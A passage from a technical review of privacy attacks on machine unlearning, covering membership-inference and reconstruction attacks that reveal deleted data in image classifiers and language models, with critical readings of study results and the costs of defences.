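Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) built the comparison into their attack in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*. The attacker has an unlearned model and some pictures of a class, and wants to know whether the model was once trained on that class. They fine-tune the model on these pictures and count the steps until it labels 75% of them correctly. A second term in the loss keeps the model's outputs on other unfamiliar pictures as they were, so that fine-tuning doesn't ruin its predictions in general.

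The speed depends on the learning rate, so the attacker repeats this at four rates. If $t_j$ is the number of steps at rate $j$ and $t_{\max}$ is the limit, set at 75, the score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{t_j}{t_{\max}}.$$

A class that comes back in 15 steps at every rate scores 0.8, and one that takes 60 steps scores 0.2. A high score suggests that the developer trained on the class and then deleted it.

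In each of 50 trials, the researchers left five classes out of the training data, trained a model on the rest, and then unlearned one of the trained classes. The attack had to tell the unlearned class from the five that the model had never seen. A simple relearning test lacks this control. The attack was right 50% of the time against retrained models, as it should be.

On CIFAR-20, which groups the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad classes, random relabelling matched retraining to within 0.6 points on test, retain and forget-set accuracy. The two also scored almost the same on the common population attack, at 1.66% for random relabelling and 1.67% for retraining. The Reminiscence Attack still recognised the deleted classes with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, while the LiRA attack, which sees only outputs, got 50%. Balanced accuracy gives deleted and never-seen classes equal weight, although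 there were five times as many never-seen classes. The Reminiscence Attack scored 95.3% on SalUn, 87.0% on fine-tuning, 68.8% on SCRUB and 63.3% on ℓ1-sparse.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The true positive rates in the CIFAR-20 results are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only 16 deleted classes. The gap between random relabelling and SCRUB is large enough to be meaningful even with so few classes, but the gap between SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse may not be.

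Xiao, Ye and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's features. In many unlearned models, pictures of the forgotten class still form a tight cluster that the last layer can easily pick out again, whereas in a model retrained without that class they are spread out. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues saw the same pattern in their plots of CIFAR-10 features, where automobiles merged with trucks after retraining but kept their own cluster after unlearning with SalUn and with ℓ1-sparse.

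The attack did better when an unlearning method left features that differed more from the retrained model's. The correlation was 0.88, but a correlation across a dozen methods can't establish the cause. The researchers' own unlearning method pushes the features of deleted pictures away from their old values, and it lowered the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-20 classes to 52.3%. Part of that success came from an added ℓ1 penalty. Without the penalty, the attack did about 35 points better on deleted classes.

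The attacker needs the model's weights and some of the deleted pictures, 3% of the class for CIFAR-20 and 20% for CIFAR-100. Someone who can only send queries could first train a copy of the model on its answers and attack the copy. This took 20 million queries for CIFAR-20, which a company might well notice. The attack on the copy still reached 83.0% for fine-tuning and 82.5% for random relabelling.

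A version for image generators comes closer to Anna's situation. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion to draw particular people, then made it forget one of them. The attacker had four public photographs of that person, none of them from the training data. A retrained model needed about 65 steps to draw the person recognisably, while a model unlearned with SalUn needed about 20. An attacker who knew how long an unfamiliar face normally takes could conclude that the developer had once trained on this one, but couldn't tell which photographs the developer had used.

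### The attack is much weaker on single photographs

The attacker can't time a mixed group of photographs in the same way, because some may have been in the training data and others not. To test single samples, the attacker instead fine-tunes the unlearned model on retained data, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and then runs LiRA on the result. If unlearning only moved the model slightly away from its original state, this extra training lets it move back, and its accuracy rises more on forgotten photographs than on unseen ones.

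Attackers rarely know which pictures the developer retained. They can instead run LiRA, select the 20,000 pictures it rates most likely to be training data, and fine-tune on those.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-20 after the deletion of a random tenth of the data. SFRon, a more elaborate method, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set.

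| Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | LiRA alone (%) | Reminiscence Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 69.1 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.8 | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| SCRUB | 73.5 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| SFRon | 69.0 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| SalUn | 65.8 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Gradient ascent and SCRUB left forget-set accuracy several points too high, so an evaluator could have suspected a failure without this attack. SFRon's forget-set accuracy was within 0.1 points of retraining's, yet the attack was right 61.7% of the time, about five points more than LiRA alone. For fine-tuning and SalUn, the extra training added less than two points to LiRA's accuracy.

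On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack did little better than guessing against most methods, with 51.6% for SCRUB and 53.4% for SalUn. A few pictures could still be badly exposed despite these averages, and the researchers report true positive rates only at a 10% false positive rate. Even so, the strong results for whole classes don't carry over to individual pictures.

This version also requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to fine-tune the model. An attacker who can only query the model is limited to ordinary LiRA and learns nothing extra about a single photograph.

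## Are forgotten texts recognisable in language models?

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, but a language model makes one for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It estimates each token's probability from the tokens before it. For a text $x$ with $k$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which evaluators often divide by $k$ to compare texts of different lengths.

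Training on a text lowers this loss, but sometimes most of the drop comes from a few tokens. Suppose an email has 50 tokens, five of which give Anna's salary. The other 45 have an average loss of 1 whether or not the model trained on the email. The five salary tokens have an average loss of 4 if the model never saw the email and 0.1 if it did. The average over the whole email is 1.30 without training and 0.91 with it. Two unrelated texts, such as a legal notice and a poem, can easily differ by more than that, so using one threshold for all texts works poorly.

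A population attack called Min-K%++ looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give each token the score

$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities that the model gives to all possible tokens at that point. They then average the lowest 40% of the scores. A higher result suggests that the model trained on the text.

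Per-sample attacks need shadow models, and pre-training a large language model dozens of times to make them is too expensive. Most studies therefore fine-tune an existing pre-trained model on a small set of texts, then unlearn some of those texts.

### Recognising a text and extracting its content

Benchmarks for language models mostly test whether the model still reveals the forgotten content. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that a model can pass such a test and still reveal which content the developer removed. Suppose a model produces gibberish when asked for Anna's salary but guesses a figure for any other employee. The gibberish doesn't reveal her salary, but it shows that the developer removed something about her.

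A model may output Anna's salary correctly because the figure also appears in a document that the developer kept. Extraction therefore doesn't prove that the model retains information from a particular deleted text, and a text may still be recognisable when extraction fails.

### Memorised texts in PaLM 2

In their PaLM 2 experiment, Hayes and colleagues added the 100 random strings, 100 invented personal details and 100 false answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses. One false answer was that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard. After 15 passes of fine-tuning, the model could complete all 300 added texts from memory.

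They did this 20 times with the data in different orders, and fine-tuned another 20 models on the ordinary examples alone. They then unlearned one group of 100 at a time. They used half the models as shadow models for U-LiRA and half as targets. The paper reports 2,400 models because it multiplies the two sets of 20, but the steps it describes produce 120 unlearned models, and each of U-LiRA's curves is based on only ten losses.

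The attacker needs the target model's loss on each text and the means to fine-tune and unlearn similar models. U-LiRA's accuracy on both the false answers and the personal details stayed at about 80% or above through ten passes of unlearning. Only the random strings were hard to recognise, and only briefly. A population attack using the same losses did much worse.

The experiment avoids one common problem by using U-LiRA, which compares the loss on a text with losses on the same text in other models. But few real deletion requests concern texts that a model was trained on 15 times and can reproduce word for word. The main results also don't include the unlearned models' performance on ordinary questions, so damage to the models could partly explain the high attack accuracy.

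### Mislabelled texts as a worst case

A model can have a low loss on a text it wasn't trained on, simply because the text resembles others in the training data. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "false memory". If an attack can't separate training texts from unseen ones even in the original model, its failure after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning worked.

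The U-LiRA+ audit, presented at ICML 2025, applies U-LiRA to deliberately mislabelled texts. A model that has never seen the sentence "I love this movie so much!" labelled as negative will almost certainly classify it as positive. If the model leans towards "negative", it was probably trained on the mislabelled sentence.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned two models with over a billion weights each, Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, to predict from a comment whether its writer was young or old, or had a high or low income. AI agents had written the comments, so they were unlikely to be in the models' pre-training data. The researchers mislabelled a set of comments, trained the models on a random half and then unlearned that half. The other half served as the unseen texts. Because the split was random, the two halves didn't differ systematically in topic or style.

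On the age task with OPT-1.3B, unlearning by gradient ascent appeared to lower the attack's true positive rate from 21.01% to 1.63% with ordinary comments, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With mislabelled comments, the rate after unlearning was still 17.23%. Retraining removed the signal, so the leak came from the unlearning method and not from the comments.

The paper's introduction gives a much higher figure, over 70% of unlearned texts, so the leak must vary widely between settings. The 0.1% false positive rate also calls for caution, because it means one false alarm per 1,000 unseen texts, and the paper lists only 64 audited comments for a forget set of the default size. The researchers must have combined results from several models, or counted the comments that the attack identified before its first false alarm.

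These models assign each comment one of two labels, so the task is closer to image classification than to writing text. Du and colleagues chose it because membership inference is still poorly defined for text generation. Their main results don't include the models' accuracy on other comments after unlearning.

RULI, the attack on samples chosen for their vulnerability, has also been tested on language models. In models fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it identified up to 54% of forgotten texts at a 1% false positive rate. That is more than twice the highest rate for vulnerable pictures in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but it comes from the most exposed setting, so it isn't typical of forgotten texts.

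### Finding one forgotten question among thousands

Deepak and colleagues report that their test, FUMA, can identify forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. A manuscript version of the paper, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes how they made each copy of Llama-2 7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, forget the answer to a single question. The questions were about either fictitious authors the model had learned about in fine-tuning (the TOFU benchmark) or public figures it knew from pre-training (the RWKU benchmark).

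The unlearning method combined gradient ascent on the chosen question and answer with ordinary training on other questions and answers, and ran for 600 passes. The researchers checked that the model then gave a different but plausible answer to the chosen question, and that its answers to neighbouring questions hadn't changed. This is some evidence, though narrow, that general performance survived.

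The attacker receives five questions without answers and must pick the one the model was made to forget. The other four come from any topic in the easy version and from the same topic in the hard version. The table shows how often the attacker's first choice was right.

| What the attacker uses | Access needed | Easy version (%) | Hard version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random guess | None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
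| GPT-4's judgement of the model's answers | Text | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Loss on the question | Loss | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | Loss | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to the other layers | Weights | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The headline success rate of 99% covers 101 of the study's 258 models, and the attack failed on one of them. With 1,000 candidate questions, far more than in the headline test, the attack's first choice was still right for 98% of the models. In a further test on 30 models, the attacker first narrowed down the topic and then searched the questions within it, which identified the right question out of 2,878 for 90% of the models.

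The last attack exploits the researchers' use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for unlearning. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Unlearning changed only the adapter, and the forgotten question produced an unusually large gradient there. To use the ratio, the attacker needs to know which weights belong to the adapter. A developer could merge the adapter into the other weights before release, or unlearn by changing all the weights. Mou and colleagues expect the attack to work when all the weights are changed, because the adapter's size made no difference. This is weak evidence, since every model they tested had a separate adapter.

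The attacks based on loss did poorly, but a model may still be unsafe when outsiders can see only its outputs. These attacks compare the losses of different questions, so they have the usual weakness of population attacks. U-LiRA did far better on PaLM 2 using only losses, although the texts there were more heavily memorised.

The attack in FUMA separates forgotten questions from retained ones that the model can still answer, whereas U-LiRA separates forgotten texts from unseen ones. The large gradient might also distinguish forgotten questions from unseen ones, but that needs a separate test.

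FUMA also assumes the attacker knows that the developer has unlearned something. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (ICLR 2026) suggests this is easy to find out. A simple classifier could detect whether a model had been through unlearning from its probabilities or even its written answers. It was right over 90% of the time even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. An attacker could use such a classifier to choose which models to examine, though it doesn't identify any forgotten text.

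### Reading the loss around a text

In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) look for traces of a forgotten text in the model's loss on slightly altered versions of it. Their method typically makes 15 variants of a text by replacing some tokens with others of similar meaning. It summarises the losses in 14 numbers, such as their average, their spread and how far they rise above the loss on the original text. A small classifier then uses these numbers to sort texts into forgotten, retained and unseen.

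In the REMIND experiments, the loss varied less across variants of a forgotten text than across variants of other texts. Averaged over the benchmarks, REMIND separated forgotten texts from the rest with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81, depending on the classifier, while the loss on the text alone gave 0.49. On paraphrased texts, REMIND's AUC fell to about 0.71.

Results differ greatly between benchmarks, which the averages do not show. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing forgotten texts from retained and unseen texts combined. WMDP is a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, and MUSE covers news articles and books. ELM, RMU and SimNPO are unlearning methods for language models.

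| Benchmark | Unlearning method | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, tree-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | ELM | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| WMDP | RMU | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | SimNPO | 0.791 | 0.753 |
| MUSE, news | SimNPO | 0.707 | 0.828 |
| MUSE, books | SimNPO | 0.594 | 0.565 |
| TOFU, 5% forgotten | SimNPO | 0.575 | 0.543 |

REMIND needs the model's loss on any text the evaluator chooses, but not its weights. It also needs up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark to train the classifier. A developer or auditor has these examples, but an outsider would rarely have them. Cohen and colleagues don't report how well the unlearned models performed on other tasks.

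### When the texts give the answer away

The highest scores in that table come from WMDP, the benchmark with the least suitable comparison texts. WMDP has no set of unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its multiple-choice test questions, which probably look quite unlike the texts that the developers unlearned. For four of the six unlearning methods tested on WMDP, REMIND identified the "unseen" group with an AUC above 0.99, but the difference in format may largely explain those scores.

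Differences in topic or date can cause the same problem, as they can with pictures. If the forget set contains news articles from 2023 and the unseen texts are from 2025, a classifier could separate them by the years and names they mention, without using the model. An attack based on loss can detect the same difference, because unfamiliar names raise the loss.

An evaluator can check whether the forgotten and unseen texts differ in themselves by training a classifier on the texts alone, which should do no better than chance if the two groups are alike. They can also run the attack on a model retrained without the forgotten texts. Suppose the attack separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.80 on the unlearned model and 0.78 on the retrained one. Nearly all of the apparent leak then comes from differences between the texts. Unlearning should therefore aim for an AUC of 0.78, because lowering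 it to 0.50 would make the forgotten texts look perfectly hidden while the model treated them very differently from a retrained one.

A safer design compares the same text in two models. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, start by comparing a text's loss with the losses of $n$ reference texts $r_1, \dots, r_n$ in a model $\theta$:

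$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(\theta,x)}{L(\theta,x)+L(\theta,r_j)}.$$

A low value means that the model finds the text more likely than the reference texts. They then compare the average value over retrained models $\theta_r$ with the average over unlearned models $\theta_u$:

$$\text{generalised exposure} = \log\mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_r)] - \log\mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_u)].$$

Suppose the reference texts all have a loss of 60. Anna's email has a loss of 60 in retrained models, so $g$ is 0.5, and 20 in unlearned models, so $g$ is 0.25. The exposure is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which indicates under-removal. If unlearning had raised the loss to 180, $g$ would be 0.75 and the exposure about −0.41, indicating over-removal. The absolute value of the exposure is a lower bound on the $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning (with $\delta = 0$), apart from the error from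 using a limited number of models.

Baluta and colleagues used this measure on a small English-German translation model, using only gradient ascent to unlearn texts. Texts unlike the rest of the training data took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning them hardly changed translation quality. Unlearning ordinary sentence pairs quickly lowered quality, although a model retrained without those few pairs would have translated as well as the original. It also made the model unlearn similar sentences in the training data, but barely affected similar sentences from outside it.

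Experiments that use unusual texts, such as random strings, false answers or wrong labels, make a leak easier to measure, but they may understate the damage that deleting ordinary texts does to the rest of the model.

### What remains in the hidden layers

A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers, the hidden state, into a score for every possible next token. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning can change how the model uses the hidden state without removing the information in it. If shifting the hidden state in some direction $v$ adds the same amount to every token's score, the output probabilities don't change, so information stored along $v$ can't be detected from them.

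They express this as two bounds on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $S$ be the meaning of the correct answer, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the token the model produces and $C$ the text so far. Then

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \epsilon_v^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for answers with meaning $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of random noise along $v$. The number $\epsilon_v$ measures how strongly the output depends on $v$. If it is zero, the output contains no information about $S$ beyond what is in the prompt, no matter how much the hidden state contains.

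The theorem is weaker than it looks because its two bounds measure different things: only the second leaves out what the prompt reveals about the answer. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the prompt, although the network computes the whole hidden state from the prompt. The mechanism is still plausible, since an image classifier can likewise hide a class by changing only its last layer.

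Researchers trained a new last layer for each level of the network on 80% of the forgotten questions and their answers, then used these layers to try to extract the answers to the other 20%. One question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, a method that treats forgotten texts as answers to avoid, the model's answer was 2004. A new last layer attached to a late level gave the correct answer, 2005. Across TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP, the researchers generally recovered more forgotten information from the inner levels than from the model's own answers.

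This is a test of extraction, and it requires the model's weights and most of the forgotten answers. It also lacks a retrained model for comparison. Training the new layer on 80% of the questions may help it answer the remaining 20%, for example if several questions concern the same fictitious author. Running the test on a retrained model would show how many answers the new layer can get right when the model has no memory of them.

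Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested whether a little further training on part of the forget set would make the model reproduce the texts again. On MUSE-News, NPO had lowered the score for reproducing articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, and 75 steps of training raised it to 41.5. For SimNPO, the score rose from 13.9 to 78.9. At least part of that rise came from the new training rather than from what the model had retained after unlearning, because 78.9 is well above the original model's 56.3.

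The five existing methods reduced general performance on this benchmark, lowering the score for questions about retained articles from 55.2 to between 40 and 43. On TOFU, the corresponding score stayed about the same or rose.

The study's Min-K%++ results show how making texts harder to extract can conflict with making them unrecognisable. The original model scored −1.8 on TOFU's forgotten texts, and four existing methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The paper's new method scored −104.6, which the researchers count as the best result because it is the lowest. They give no score for a retrained model, but it seems very unlikely that a model would score so low on texts merely because it had never seen them. An attacker who looked for unusually low scores could probably recognise these texts at once.

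### Texts from pre-training

Very little of this evidence concerns texts used in pre-training. Membership attacks on such texts usually fail even before unlearning. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the enormous amount of training data and to each text typically being used only once. Unlearning then makes many updates aimed at a handful of texts, and membership attacks work well under those conditions. A deletion request could therefore make a previously unrecognisable text recognisable as training data.

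FUMA offers some support for this. Its attack worked about as well for public figures the model knew from pre-training as for authors it learned about in fine-tuning. But facts about famous people appear in many documents, and the researchers unlearned questions and answers written for a benchmark. The attack identified which fact the developer had suppressed, not whether a particular document was in the training data.

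To find out what happens to a single document, such as an email of Anna's that appeared once among trillions of words of training data, an evaluator would need models pre-trained with and without it. They could do this with small models, but the results might not hold for the largest ones. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found that unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, so tests on small ones could underestimate the risk.

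## What does comparing the model before and after deletion reveal?

Most of the attacks so far use only the model after deletion. But some people will have used the model before deletion and kept its answers or a copy of its weights, so they can compare the two versions. The outputs tend to change most on the deleted samples, even if the developer deletes them perfectly, by retraining from scratch.

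Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*. Suppose a model reveals the sum of the thousands of records it was trained on. That sum reveals little about any one record. But if the developer deletes Anna's record and retrains the model, subtracting the new sum from the old one gives her record exactly.

Subtraction also helps against a classifier. In the earlier invented example, a shared threshold was right only 58% of the time because some pictures are much easier to classify than others. Suppose training on a picture raises its logit by 2, and retraining without it removes those 2 again. The picture's difficulty affects both models equally, so it cancels out when the attacker subtracts one logit from the other. If each logit varies between models with a standard deviation of 1, the difference varies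 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. A shared threshold of 1 is then right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 76\%.$$

An attack on the retrained model alone would be right 50% of the time.

Thorough deletion makes this attack easier, whereas leaving the model unchanged would give the attacker nothing to compare. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the same conflict in language models, where a difference big enough to prove that a deletion happened is also big enough to reveal what the developer deleted.

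### The first study

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test such an attack. The attacker can query both models for probabilities and tries to determine whether the developer deleted a particular sample. The attacker first trains shadow models, retrains them with one sample removed at a time, and records the probabilities for that sample before and after. The attacker then uses these probabilities to train a classifier to distinguish deleted samples from samples that neither version used.

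The classifier can receive the two lists of probabilities side by side, or only the difference between them. The full lists worked better on overfitted models, where high confidence already reveals which samples were used in training, while the difference worked better on models that generalise well.

The table gives AUCs after full retraining without one sample. Adult, Accident and Insta-NY contain tabular records, not pictures.

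| Dataset and model | Training minus test accuracy (points) | Ordinary attack on the original model | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Accident, decision tree | 2.1 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
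| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The table only partly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models that generalise well lose the most privacy relative to an ordinary attack. In the first three rows, the ordinary attack is no better than guessing and the new one is nearly always right. But the next two models generalise even better, and the new attack barely beats guessing against them. Among the neural networks in the table, the most overfitted one loses the most.

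The type of model seems to matter at least as much as how well it generalises. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing one sample can change the structure of a decision tree. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining adds little randomness that could hide the effect of a deletion. Neural networks vary more from one training run to the next.

Deleting several samples at once can weaken the attack. On Insta-NY with logistic regression, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 when one sample was deleted to 0.842 when ten were. Splitting the data into five shards also weakened the attack, probably because each sample then influences only one of the five models whose predictions the developer averages.

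Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on ResNet-18 networks after retraining, in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*. Its AUC was 0.60 on chest X-rays, 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on celebrity faces. An ordinary attack on the original models stayed close to 0.5, so the comparison revealed extra information, but much less than Chen and colleagues' highest figures suggest.

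### Telling forgotten, retained and unseen samples apart

Chen and colleagues' main attack separates forgotten samples from unseen ones. Someone investigating Anna may also want to know whether the developer still uses her photograph. In May 2026, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* introduced TC-UMIA, a population attack that classifies samples as forgotten, retained or unseen.

TC-UMIA uses only the probability of the correct label, $p$ before the deletion and $p^-$ after it. Both values are usually high for retained pictures and lower for unseen ones. For forgotten pictures, the probability starts high and then falls, so the difference $p - p^-$ distinguishes them from the other two groups. The sum $p + p^-$ helps to separate retained pictures from unseen ones. A small neural network learns the boundaries between the three groups from shadow models.

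The researchers deleted 2% of the training pictures from ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how often the attack identified the right group, where guessing would give 33%. The last column gives the share of forgotten pictures the attack identified at a 5% false positive rate.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 (%) | CINIC-10 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100, forgotten pictures identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
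| Retraining | 80.0 | 59.3 | 92.5 | 69.0 |
| Sharded training | 82.3 | 59.0 | 95.6 | 82.3 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 80.0 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 68.4 |
| SCRUB | 73.6 | 57.0 | 89.3 | 37.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.9 | 56.9 | 82.9 | 18.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the two exact methods, retraining and sharded training, exposed far more forgotten pictures than SCRUB or gradient ascent did. Sharding gave no protection here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

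TC-UMIA also did better than simpler ways of using the same two models. On CIFAR-100 after retraining, a three-group version of Chen and colleagues' attack was right 62.1% of the time, and combining the answers from an ordinary membership attack on each model gave 57.0%. The attacker doesn't need to know the developer's exact setup, since TC-UMIA lost at most about four points when the shadow models had a different architecture.

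However, the networks were extremely overfitted. The retrained TinyImageNet network correctly classified almost every retained picture but only 12.7% of test pictures, so many forgotten pictures were classified correctly before deletion and incorrectly afterwards. When the researchers used networks with little overfitting before and after the deletion, TC-UMIA was right only 37.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CINIC-10. This fits the neural network results in Chen and colleagues' table better than their conclusion about models that generalise well.

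### Using a deletion to find out who remains

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who is also the user requesting the deletion. This user queries the model before and after the deletion and tries to work out whose data the developer still has. Hayes and colleagues had already found that unlearning can leave some retained pictures more exposed, even to an attacker who sees only the unlearned model. The Dual-View Inference Attack also uses the change between the two versions.

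The attack's score for a picture is the correct label's probability after the deletion minus its probability before. In the experiments, this probability hardly changed for retained pictures, which both models had trained on, but it changed more for unseen ones. The attack fits one bell curve to each group's scores and assigns each picture to the group whose curve makes its score more likely.

When ResNet-18 was retrained without 5% of its CIFAR-10 training data, the attack could tell retained from unseen pictures 93.9% of the time by comparing the original and retrained models' confidence. Its accuracy was 84.2% using only the original model's confidence and 85.8% using only the retrained model's. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the comparison raised accuracy from about 70% to 82.1%.

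Some of this gain may not come from the deletion. Two networks trained on identical data with different random seeds would probably also agree more on their training pictures than on others. The researchers would need to compare two such networks to isolate the effect of the deletion. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, validation accuracy also fell from 81.3% to 67.1%, far more than losing 5% of the data would normally cause. On SVHN it fell by less than a point, so lost accuracy can't explain the whole result.

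The size of the deletion probably matters too. When Chen and colleagues deleted a single sample, the AUC for recognising retained samples stayed below 0.6.

Perfect retraining can even reveal another person's exact data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the median as an example. Suppose a system publishes the median of three salaries, €30,000, €40,000 and €50,000. When the person earning €30,000 asks for deletion, the median rises from €40,000 to €45,000. If that person knows that two people remain and that one earns €40,000, they can work out that the other earns €50,000. The paper acknowledges that publishing an exact median is already very non-private, but it also proves that definitions based on perfect retraining permit systems that leak their whole dataset after a small number of deletions.

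### Rebuilding what the developer deleted

With access to the weights, an attacker can sometimes recover a deleted record without having a candidate in mind. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show this for linear regression. Let $\beta^+$ be the weights before the deletion, $\beta^-$ the weights after full retraining, and $x$ the deleted record's inputs. Then

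$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and the matrix $C$ describes how the inputs vary together in the training data. The attacker can estimate $C$ from public data of the same kind. The value of $\alpha$ is unknown, but such models normally include a constant input of 1, so the attacker rescales the result until that entry equals 1.

The reconstruction was nearly perfect for linear regression, although ordinary membership attacks on such models did little better than guessing. The attack also produced recognisable reconstructions of deleted CIFAR-10 pictures from simple classifiers built on fixed features. In each case, the models before and after differed by only one deletion. For more complex models, the formula is only an approximation.

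Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted deleted text by comparing two language models. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of the data. If $p_o$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to the next token, the attack scores each token by

$$\log p_r + w\,(\log p_o - \log p_r).$$

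With $w = 1$, this recovers the original model. A larger $w$ exaggerates what the deletion removed. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to reproduce the second half exactly. The table shows how often this succeeded on the MUSE benchmark.

| Model | Retrained version only (%) | Original version only (%) | Both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
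| Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

For Llama 2, most of the exposure comes from the original model, which the attacker could have used even if nothing had been deleted. For Phi-1.5, comparing the two models more than doubles the exposure. Wu and colleagues chose a value of $w$ that worked well for each model, so an attacker who had to guess it might do somewhat worse.

### What the defences cost

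*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tested three defences against TC-UMIA on a small image network, with retraining as the unlearning method. The first is to publish only the predicted label. The second is dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The third is differentially private training, which limits each sample's effect on the weights and adds noise, with a smaller $\varepsilon$ giving more protection.

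| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: test accuracy (%) | CINIC-10: attack accuracy (%) | CINIC-10: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 | 77.2 | 55.6 |
| Labels only | 53.3 | 68.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 40.1 |

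Differential privacy brings the attack almost down to guessing, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers test accuracy by at least 18 points. Xue and colleagues found that it reduced their attack to between 51% and 53% after retraining, while validation accuracy fell by between 33% and 43%. The TC-UMIA researchers prefer dropout as a compromise, although it still leaves the attack well above 33%.

Publishing only labels does not reduce the model's accuracy, but it is uncertain how well this protects deleted samples. The same paper reports TC-UMIA's label-only accuracy on CINIC-10 as 62.5% in one table and 69.2% in another. Chen and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities almost defeated their attack, because deleting a sample rarely changes the label the model gives it. However, Qian and colleagues also tested two label-only attacks that make small, deliberate changes to the pictures, and these had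 AUCs of 0.93 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 after retraining, far above the 0.66 of Chen and colleagues' attack with full probabilities.

### Who can see both versions?

An attacker can most realistically get both versions when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloaded the original can keep it. If the model is behind an online service, the attacker must have saved its outputs on the right samples before the deletion, or the old version must still be available. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, note that OpenAI offers dated model versions and that the platforms DataRobot and H2O MLOps also support several versions of a model.

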